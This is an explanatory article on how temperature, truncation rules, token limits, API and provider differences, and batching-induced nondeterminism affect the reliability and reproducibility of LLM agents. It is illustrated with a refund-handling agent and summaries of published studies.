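# How temperature, token limits, providers and model changes alter the behaviour of LLM agents

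## From a prompt to an agent's action

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in steps. The model produces text, and the program runs any action specified in the text, such as a database query or a payment. The program then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next piece of text. Companies use these agents to write software, answer customers and do research.

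An agent's model only roughly determines how the agent behaves. Its behaviour also depends on how its software picks each word from the options the model scores, how long a response may be, which company runs the model and with what software, and whether the instructions suit that model. Some of these factors rarely matter, while others can stop an agent from working altogether, and it is hard to guess which without knowing how a prompt becomes an action.

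Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that order A173 arrived broken, the shop's policy allows a refund, and the agent should respond with a request that the shop's payment code can read:

```
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A173", "amount": 40.00, "reason": "damaged"}}
```

This is JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Several details below come from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial that uses a similar support agent to explain why agents vary from run to run.

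### One step, start to finish

The scaffold, which is the software around the model, supplies the instructions (refund policy, tone of voice), the conversation so far and the definitions of the tools the agent may use. The definition of `issue_refund` gives the tool's name, its purpose and a schema for its arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends these three parts as separate fields. OpenAI's server then arranges them into a prompt under a system message that the server controls, so a developer who uses a hosted model doesn't write the whole prompt. Codex also ships with different base instructions for different models.

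The model takes one long sequence of tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of one. The chat template turns messages and tool definitions into that exact sequence, with special markers to show where each message begins and who wrote it. These markers differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of open models, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which come from the same base model but use different markers. The wrong markers would make either model drastically worse. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the model's reply. Without it, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it.

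For this sequence the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software then converts the logits into probabilities and picks one token. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidates, treating each tool name as a single token:

| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.64 |
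| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.02 |

The agent looks up the order every time under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, but does something else in about 36% of runs under random sampling. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much probability unlikely tokens get, raises or lowers that figure. The mechanism is real, but the numbers are invented, and a capable model would normally put nearly all the probability on one option in a clear-cut case.

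The system adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, the model computes new logits, and the process repeats for the next token. Generation stops when the model produces a special stop token or when the response reaches its output cap, the maximum number of tokens it may contain (developers often set this as `max_tokens`). The cap applies regardless of content, so it can cut off a response in the middle of an order number.

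The model's output is still only text, so a parser has to find the tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to run a function. The parser has to match the model's format. In Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the model puts a JSON object between a pair of tags. In Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, the model writes the word "call", a colon, the function's name and then the arguments in braces with special quotation markers, which a standard JSON parser would reject. With a hosted model, the provider usually does the parsing and returns a structured object to the developer. On a local machine, the parsing is done by the inference engine (the software that runs the model's weights, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp) or by the developer's own code.

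The scaffold then issues the refund, adds the call and its result to the conversation, and queries the model again. Hydari and Iqbal write the cycle as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

where, in round r, the agent's state S leads to an output Y, the parser turns the output into an action A, the action brings back an observation O, and all of this goes into the next state. Codex repeats the cycle until the model returns a plain message with no tool call, which by Bolin's account can take hundreds of calls. The prompt grows all the while. Since a model can handle only so many tokens in one call (its context window), Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one before space runs out. The full record of outputs, calls and results in one attempt is the agent's trajectory.

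### What the payment code takes for granted

The shop's payment code relies on at least five properties of the model's output that the loop above does not guarantee. These are the refund agent's downstream assumptions.

- The JSON parses. OpenAI's *Chat* reference warns that models sometimes produce invalid JSON or invent parameters, and advises developers to validate the arguments before running anything. OpenAI's "strict" mode makes calls follow the schema reliably; without it, OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes adherence as best effort. Even strict mode can't ensure that 40.00 is the right amount.
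- The tool name exists. A call to `refund_order` is perfectly good JSON, but the shop has no such tool. A related assumption is that there will be exactly one call, when a response can contain none or several.
- The finish reason is "tool_calls". OpenAI's older interface for developers, the Chat Completions API, labels each response with the reason it ended: "stop" for a natural end, "length" for the output cap, "tool_calls" for a tool call, "content_filter" for a blocked response. Plenty of code checks this label before looking for a call. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Function call with finish_reason of stop*, a developer reported that an application already in production had begun to receive "stop" after some tool calls. A user of Google's OpenAI-compatible service described the same mismatch in *The finish_reason is 'stop' instead of 'tool_calls' in OpenAI-compatible endpoint*. Forum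 posts can't tell us how common this is, only that it happens.
- The answer is complete. A call that the cap cuts in half will usually fail to parse, which is the lucky case. A truncated message to the customer can pass for a finished one unless the code checks the label.
- The same case gets the same decision. Two customers with identical complaints should both get a refund, or neither should.

Code can check a single response for bad JSON, an unknown tool, an unexpected finish reason or a cut-off, but finding inconsistency requires comparing responses, because two contradictory decisions may each look fine alone. Vincent Schmalbach's *How Model Updates Break LLM Reproducibility*, a developer's guide, describes a similar problem after model updates, where the JSON remains valid but the meaning of a field changes, so the parser accepts it and a business rule then produces the wrong decision.

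A change of model can break several assumptions at once. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer who moves a tool-using agent to GPT-6 Astra has to switch to the newer Responses API and remove the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* shows that this interface returns a list of typed items instead of a message with a finish reason, so code that checks for the finish reason "tool_calls" would never find it. The interface reports a cut-off in a separate field, which OpenAI's *Cancel a response* page documents. OpenAI also warns that Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification. The refund agent could therefore ask the customer a sensible question when the payment code expects JSON.

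### Why a model name does not identify a system

Everything so far fits into one expression:

output = F(weights, prompt, template, sampling settings, limits, engine, scaffold)

Strictly, these inputs fix the probabilities of the possible outputs, and a random draw then selects one. The model's name identifies only the weights, and not always those, since a provider (the organisation whose API serves the model) can point an existing name at a new version. The provider also chooses the engine and hardware, and often the template and default settings. An agent also takes input from the outside world, so two runs are not the same experiment if, for example, the order database changes between them.

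In OpenAI's own tests, reasoning models such as GPT-5 did 3% better on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, through the Responses API than through Chat Completions, with the same prompt and setup. OpenAI wants developers to move to the Responses API, the newer interface, which is a reason for some caution about the result. But an effect of that size is plausible because the Responses API can carry a model's earlier reasoning from one turn to the next.

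OpenAI's format stores a tool call's arguments as a JSON string, while Hugging Face's Transformers library expects a dictionary. Hugging Face warns that passing a string to Transformers can cause errors or strange model behaviour. A developer who moves the refund agent from a hosted model to a local one could therefore give the model a garbled history of its own tool calls, even without changing the instructions.

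### Why agents are more exposed than single answers

A person who reads a chatbot's answer will skip over an odd word, but an agent's output goes to code that acts on it, and then into the next prompt. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different sets of customers.

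Length makes this worse. Suppose the refund agent produces 200 tokens, a short explanation followed by the call, and each token is acceptable with probability 0.999. If the tokens are independent, the probability that all 200 are acceptable is 0.999^200, or about 0.82. At 0.99 per token, it is about 0.13. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to the steps of a task. A model that gets each step right with probability p gets t steps right with probability p^t, so its chance of completing a task without error falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. A different setting or engine might therefore cause a small change in reliability that can go unnoticed in one step but has an obvious effect over a long task.

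Treating token errors as independent and every token as equally important is a simplification. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5–10% of tokens involve a consequential choice, and that the rest become nearly certain as context builds up. In the refund call, the tool name, order number and amount matter a great deal, while the braces and quotation marks are easy to predict. If 10 of the 200 tokens each go wrong with probability 0.01 and the others never do, the chance of a correct output is about 0.90 rather than 0.13. Arbuzov and colleagues built their model from other people's results and have not measured its error rates together on one benchmark. A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), re-examines the best-known evidence of steep decline and attributes the decline mainly to the structure of the task, such as how many facts the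 model must combine, rather than to the number of tokens. The figures of 0.82 and 0.13 therefore show how sensitive the result is to the error rate per token, but are no use as forecasts.

Errors can also make later errors more likely, which the simple formula leaves out. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers planted more mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models did worse at turn 100. Larger models showed the same weakness. Models that reason before they answer largely avoided it, which should help current agents, since most of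 the strongest models now work that way.

Agents can recover from some errors, because a failed call returns an error message and the model can try again. How often they do depends on the model. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, with another model judging what counted as an error. Errors occurred in 96% of trajectories on one benchmark and 79% on the other. The agent later corrected about 19% of its faulty steps, and it fixed every error in only 14% of the trajectories that contained any. A frontier model would presumably do much better. But some mistakes are hard for any model to correct, because an early error can spread into the agent's environment as well as its context, as Zhuang, Chen and colleagues point out in *AgentRewind* (2026). For example, if the shop has already paid the wrong customer, the model can't recover the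 money just by generating a better next token.

### Wording, decisions and success rates

A claim that an agent "behaves differently" under a new setting can refer to a change in its wording, its decisions or its success rate. The wording changes if the agent gives the reason for a refund as "damaged" in one run and "arrived broken" in another. This matters only if later code looks for the exact string "damaged". The decision changes if the agent refunds order A173 in one run and passes it to a human in the next. The success rate is the share of many cases that the agent handles correctly.

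An agent's success rate, its individual decisions and the exact text of its outputs can change independently. Suppose the refund agent gets 80 of 100 test cases right both before and after a change of provider. As many as 40 cases may still have switched, 20 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. All 100 outputs could also differ in their exact text while every decision stays the same. An average score is also a poor measure of consistency, which is why some evaluations report pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed.

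## Temperature and the rules for choosing the next token

Temperature is usually the first setting a developer changes when an agent behaves inconsistently. Changing it between 0 and 1 tends to have little effect on an agent's average score, although it can change individual decisions. At temperatures well above 1, the outcome depends almost entirely on the truncation rule, which removes unlikely tokens before the software samples one. Developers can no longer change either setting on some recent models.

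### What temperature does to the probabilities

Suppose the refund agent's next token has three candidates: issue the refund (logit 5), escalate to a person (logit 3) and deny the request (logit 1). The software divides each logit z by the temperature T and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. They add up to 171.2, so the refund gets 148.4/171.2, or 0.87. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

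| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| issue the refund | 5 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| escalate to a person | 3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| deny the request | 1 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Temperature changes the gaps between the candidates' probabilities but not their order. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference in their logits divided by T. If the logit for a refund is 2 higher than the logit for an escalation, a refund is about 7 times as likely at T = 1, less than 3 times at T = 2, and 55 times at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Software can't divide by zero, so it treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

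An example with three candidates understates the effect of high temperatures, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of tokens that would make no sense. If there are one good token and 100,000 bad ones, each 20 logits below it, the bad tokens together have a 0.02% chance of selection at T = 1, 14% at T = 1.5 and 82% at T = 2, even though each one remains unlikely. Real distributions are less neat, but the arithmetic suggests why raising the temperature above 1 can make nonsensical choices much more common, while lowering it shrinks a tail that was already negligible.

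### Truncation rules and their order

Truncation rules exist to cut off that tail. They differ in how they decide where it starts:

- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens.
- Top-p ranks tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction p of the top token's.
- Top-nσ ("top n sigma") keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest logit.

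With temperature applied first, the refund agent's three candidates fare as follows.

| Rule | Kept at T = 0.5 | Kept at T = 1 | Kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Min-p, p = 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Top-p and min-p let in more tokens as the temperature rises, because they act on probabilities that the temperature has already flattened. Top-nσ lets in the same tokens at any temperature, because dividing every logit by T scales the standard deviation and each token's distance from the top logit by the same factor.

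The software can instead truncate before it applies the temperature. At T = 1, top-p with p = 0.95 keeps the refund and the escalation and drops the denial. Applying a temperature of 2 to the remaining two then gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the system never denies these refunds. If the software applies the temperature first, top-p keeps all three candidates and the denial gets a probability of 0.09, so a system with the same settings denies 9% of them.

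Roush, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) that inference engines apply temperature and truncation in different orders. Hugging Face's Transformers, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first by default. Moving a local agent from llama.cpp to vLLM with the same settings therefore changes how it samples, unless the temperature is exactly 1.

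### What happens above 1

Roush and colleagues ran 29 open-weight models, from 1 billion to 122 billion parameters, on ten benchmarks and a retrieval test. The most important results for agents come from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent tries to fix real issues from GitHub projects and succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on the same 100 issues under each sampling rule and kept everything else the same. The table gives the number of issues resolved.

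| Rule | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Min-p, p = 0.1 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 |

The choice of rule makes no visible difference at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 it determines whether the agent works at all. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also resolved nothing at temperature 2 under top-p, but resolved 72% and 58% of 50 issues under top-nσ. In a later test on 100 new issues, with the plan registered in advance, top-nσ resolved 46%, 62% and 53% across the three models at temperature 2, and top-p again resolved none.

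The cause is malformed commands, since a shell command has to be exact and one stray character makes it unreadable. At temperature 1.5, the top-k agents produced about 15 malformed commands per attempt and the top-p agents 6.6, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. At temperature 2, agents whose rule allowed very unlikely tokens lasted between three and nine steps before the scaffold ended the attempt, too early for the quality of their reasoning to matter.

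Roush and colleagues also counted how many candidate tokens each rule kept as ten models wrote long stories. Top-p's median candidate set grew from 2 tokens at temperature 1 to about 41,500 at 1.5 and about 90,000 at 2, which is most of the vocabulary of many models. Min-p's grew from 1 to 14, and top-nσ's stayed at 1. Top-k always kept about 50, which is too many when the model is nearly certain of the next character, because a high temperature then gives the other 49 a real chance of being chosen.

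Researchers tried to improve top-nσ by always keeping at least two candidate tokens. This small change stopped models from repeating themselves in fiction but harmed coding agents. The share of issues resolved dropped to 42% at temperature 1.5 and 22% at temperature 2, and malformed commands at temperature 2 rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per attempt. An agent has many steps at which only one token is right, and keeping a second candidate at those steps can only do harm.

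If high temperature causes harm by letting in bad tokens, truncating before applying temperature should prevent it, and for several rules it did. In a writing test that another model scored out of 10, min-p with temperature applied first fell from 4.6 at temperature 1 to 1.1 at temperature 3. With truncation first, it still scored 4.6 at temperature 3. Top-p recovered only partly, because even at temperature 1 it keeps many unlikely tokens when the probability is spread widely. On a separate benchmark of long structured output, scored by fixed criteria, llama.cpp's default combination of sampling rules got 22% at temperature 2 with truncation first and 8% with temperature first.

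Gemma-4-31B did not collapse at temperature 1.5. It resolved 49–55% of the new issues with every rule tested, and in story writing its median top-p set was a single token. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap Google builds into the model's logits keeps the distribution peaked, but they did not isolate its effect. They also did not run the Gemma coding agents at temperature 2, where the median top-p set in story writing grew to 33 tokens.

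Few people would run an agent at temperature 2, but performance on long reasoning starts to fall at lower temperatures. With top-p at 0.95, Qwen3.8-27B solved about 61% of a set of programming problems at temperature 1 and 51% at 1.3. With the other rules for choosing the next token, raising the temperature over that range did not reduce the score.

These results are strong, but they come only from open models, since closed providers do not give users this much control over sampling, and from agents that all used one scaffold. Three of the paper's authors had earlier published min-p, so they had no obvious reason to favour top-nσ over it.

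### Between 0 and 1

Most agents run in this range, where average effects are small. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They wrote 1,094 factual questions on which reputable sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, and a model had to recall both answers from memory. They ran four open models at temperatures 0 and 1 and kept everything else fixed. The share of questions for which a model gave both answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. However, answers could be no longer than three sentences, so the test is weak evidence about errors that build up over a long task.

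Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. A score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three points, so a six-point spread is unsurprising, and a test of this size could miss a real effect of several points. Epoch AI also found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 across four software libraries used to run this benchmark.

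Agent benchmarks are noisier still. Roush and colleagues ran the same coding test twice, with 50 issues and up to 500 steps per attempt. At temperature 1, the score fell from 46% to 38% with top-p, and from 46% to 30% with no truncation. A developer who lowers the temperature, reruns 50 test cases and sees an eight-point gain therefore has almost no evidence that the change helped.

It is roughly true that temperature doesn't matter below 1 for short answers with some truncation, but this is less safe to assume otherwise. The exceptions are mostly in long outputs. On the structured-output benchmark, the score for sampling without truncation fell from 28.6% at temperature 0.7 to 22.7% at temperature 1, while top-p lost two points and top-nσ half a point. This fits the way a small chance of choosing a bad token adds up over thousands of tokens. On competition mathematics, top-p scored 42.4%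 at temperature 0.6 and 37.5% at temperature 1 in one group of six models. In a second group of four, tested on a partly different set of problems, its score didn't change.

An average success rate that stays flat as the temperature changes can also hide large changes on individual questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tracked each question separately, typically drawing 1,500 answers to it at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four fairly small models. For nearly every question, the model either solved it every time at temperature 0 and became less reliable as the temperature rose, or failed every time at 0, did best at some higher temperature and then got worse. At temperature 0 a model gives the same answer each time, provided nothing else in the system varies, so its chance of success on a given question is either 0 or 1.

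The two profiles can cancel out. Suppose the refund agent handles 70 of 100 cases correctly at temperature 0 and always fails the other 30. At temperature 1, it gets each of the 70 right with probability 0.9 and each of the 30 with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show what an average conceals:

| Measure | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 70% | 69% |
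| All of four attempts succeed | 70% | 46% |
| At least one of four attempts succeeds | 70% | 88% |

Raising the temperature barely changed pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, but cut pass^4, the chance that four attempts all succeed, by a third. Which temperature is better depends on the agent. A coding agent that can run tests and discard failures benefits from variety. A refund agent gets one attempt per customer, and a shop may prefer its errors to recur on the same kinds of case, where staff can find and fix them, rather than occur at random.

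### Where models differ

The size and even the direction of temperature's effect depend on the model. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. The models had to turn written descriptions of mechanical systems into working simulation code. Each run had 1,000 tasks, so the results are less noisy than most.

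The two Gemma 4 models' scores barely changed with temperature. Without extended reasoning, the other four models got worse as the temperature rose. Ministral-3, the weakest of the six, dropped from 54% to 42%. At medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b got better as the temperature rose. The task is like agent work in a way that Pan and colleagues' questions are not, because a simulation contains many exact values and one wrong value fails the whole task.

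*2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026) gives much weaker evidence for the same conclusion, and it tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded. The models chose between options in insurance cases and in gambles with unknown odds. A statistical model estimated how closely their choices followed expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. GPT-4o's choices followed it less closely as the temperature rose, and the estimated probability that this trend was real was at least 98% on both tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a weak trend on the gambles and essentially none on the insurance cases.

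The evidence that Claude was more robust is tentative, because the study was exploratory and the probability that the two models really differed was only about 80%. GPT-4o's temperatures also went up to 1.5, while Claude's stopped at 1, the top of Anthropic's range. Behaviour can change sharply above 1, so some of the difference may come from GPT-4o's higher temperatures.

The same temperature affects models differently because each model spreads out its logits differently, so developers of open models recommend different settings. Pan and colleagues followed these recommendations in their main tests: temperature 1, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for Qwen3.5; temperature 1, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64 for Gemma 4; and temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for OLMo. When a developer swaps one model for another, the new model's recommended settings are therefore a better starting point than the old temperature.

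### Why a low temperature can hurt a reasoning model

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 for every Gemini 3 model. This departs from the long-standing advice to use a low temperature for precise work and a high one for creative work. Google warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning, and says it optimised the models' reasoning for the default setting.

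A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and it may get stuck in a loop, repeating the same passage. Each repeat tends to make another more likely, because the model continues the pattern in its context. If, at the end of each repeat, the model gives a 10% probability to a token that would lead it out of the loop, then at temperature 1 it escapes within 20 repeats 88% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the 10% becomes about 1.2%, and the model escapes within 20 repeats only 22% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the model repeats itself until it reaches the output cap.

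Roush and colleagues found that greedy decoding was the worst option they tried on competition mathematics at ordinary temperatures, with 30.6% correct across six models. Between 50% and 61% of its reasoning traces ended in a loop. Top-nσ scored 9 to 16 points higher at every temperature they tested, and 3–21% of its traces looped. All of these models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may loop less. Still, a developer who sets the temperature to 0 to make a small local reasoning model more dependable could easily make it less dependable.

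Other evidence suggests that the warning does not apply to every task. Pan and colleagues used temperature 0 for the models they accessed through an API, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, against Google's advice. Gemini still came second of 32 models and failed to recall any correct answer on only 2.2% of questions. The four open models in the study did no worse at 0 than at 1. Recalling a date takes much less reasoning than solving a competition problem, so there is less text in which a loop can start. A low temperature may do no harm in an agent that makes short, simple tool calls, but the default is safer for one that plans at length, unless the developer's own tests favour another setting.

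### When the setting disappears

Some models no longer let developers adjust temperature. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its migration guide that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject with an error any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a value other than the default. Most of Anthropic's software libraries still include these settings to support older models, so a program that uses them passes its type checks and fails only when it sends a request. Versions 1.0 and later of the Python library omit the settings, so the program fails before it contacts the server. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when they move a tool-using agent to GPT-6 Astra. The Gemini 3 models still accept the setting, but Google advises against using it.

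A developer who gets an error at least knows that something has changed. If a library or intermediary service removes the unsupported setting before forwarding the request, the call succeeds and the developer may still believe that the agent runs at temperature 0. Published research can have the same problem. Pan and colleagues list temperature 0 for all their API models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's guide lists only two breaking changes between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and neither concerns sampling. Opus 4.8 therefore probably rejects the setting too, in which case it ran at its default temperature.

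The settings that remain do a different job. Reasoning effort, for example, controls how much a model reasons, not how randomly it picks tokens.

A developer can recover some consistency by sampling several times and taking a vote. In the softmax example, a single draw at temperature 1 issues the refund 87% of the time. A majority vote over five independent draws issues it about 98% of the time, the same as one draw at temperature 0.5, but costs five times as much. Like a low temperature, voting makes the model's most likely action even more likely, so if that action is wrong, the agent will be wrong more consistently.

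Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling*, tried a version of this with agents. At each step the model proposed several actions, and if they disagreed, an aggregation step selected one. They conclude that greedy decoding leaves some of a model's knowledge of tools unused, but their figures only partly support this. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, repeated sampling without their other additions raised Qwen3-8B's score from 32.75% to 42.75% but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 46% to 44%. Because they changed the temperature and added the aggregation step at the same time, the smaller model's gain may not be due to temperature at all. Simple majority voting was more stable than asking the model to choose among its own proposals, but it suits short structured calls better than agents that act by writing code, because two correct programs rarely match word for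 word.

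## Why runs differ at temperature zero

At temperature 0, an agent often behaves differently when given the same input twice, even though the software always takes the most likely token. The main reason is that a server processes each request together with other people's requests, and the number of other requests slightly changes the arithmetic. A short answer usually stays the same or changes only superficially, but a coding agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in another.

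### How other requests change the arithmetic

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100 each time, so the total is 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again gives 100, but the second gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Many models use a number format called bfloat16, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, although the hardware usually adds at higher precision and rounds at the end.

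A language model adds up long lists of numbers in almost every layer, in an order that depends on how busy the server is. Servers group requests into batches because a GPU handles many at once far more efficiently than one at a time, and requests can join or leave a batch after every token. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, show how this affects a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone in its batch, some of the GPU's processors would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the sum between two processors, which add one pair each. In a batch of four requests, there is enough work to keep the processors busy, so one processor adds all four numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busy one.

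Such differences pass through the model's layers and shift the final logits slightly, usually too little to change which token is picked. When the refund agent's logit for a refund is 2 higher than its logit for an escalation, a shift of 0.01 makes no difference. But if the refund has a probability of 0.500 and the escalation 0.499, their logits differ by only ln(0.500/0.499), or about 0.002, and a shift of 0.01 can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks the escalation, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

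In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again under normal traffic, and compared the outputs token by token. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first difference, most outputs differed again almost immediately. *MarginGate* (2026) also reports that the chosen token rarely changes between runs, and that it changes where the top two logits are nearly tied.

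In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 (Horace He, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so this first difference changed only the wording.

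### Why GPU concurrency is not the main culprit

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish normally doesn't explain why runs differ, although this is a popular explanation. The finishing order matters when each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add, because the order of additions then changes at random from run to run. Some GPU programs work this way, but the computation a model performs to generate text normally contains no atomic adds.

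Two small experiments in the post separate the explanations. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time, despite the concurrency. Multiplying one row on its own gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore repeat its outputs. The batches vary with other people's traffic, which a user can neither see nor control. Servers that run on CPUs or on Google's TPU chips have the same problem. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which examines GPU code, likewise treats atomic adds as uncommon and identifies changes in how the software splits up a sum as a central source of variation.

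Like batch size, the way a server splits prompts can change the computation. Servers often process long prompts in chunks, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) shows how one prompt can change where the server cuts another. With two 6,000-token prompts and a chunk size of 8,192, the first chunk holds all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt were shorter, the chunk would hold more of the second. Caching can also change the computation, which is why *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to hold across the whole serving system. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs also altered greedy outputs, most of all in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

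Developers generally can't avoid the batching effect with a hosted model, but running a local model for one user at a time should remove most of it.

### What repeatable output costs

The simplest remedy is to run every request alone, but that leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a low-level routine that runs on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. The lab had to change three operations: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Attention was the hardest to change. Kernels often divide a long context into however many pieces will keep the GPU busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become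 three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

This is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. The table shows four measurements, converted to the same unit.

| Measured by | Models | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | 38% |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B | about 26% on average |
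| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 24–36% |
| Zhao and colleagues | three large open models | up to 74% |

Gond's and Zhao's teams were each promoting an alternative to batch-invariant kernels, so they had some reason to make the kernels look slow. But LMSYS, in its post announcing these kernels for SGLang, reported a slowdown similar to the one Gond's team found on a model of similar size. The 74% figure is a worst case from much larger models.

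The slowdown also affects every request in the batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server processing 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to go through the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

Their alternative, LLM-42, applies only to the requests that need it. The server drafts tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, then periodically reruns the latest few dozen through the model in a block of fixed size. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the size is the same, so this check gives the same result in every run. If a drafted token differs from the checked one, the server discards the draft from that token onwards and continues from the checked version. It releases only checked tokens to the user. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. *MarginGate* checks only the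 steps where the top two logits are close. These made up 15–19% of steps on two small models, and checking them was enough to make greedy output repeatable.

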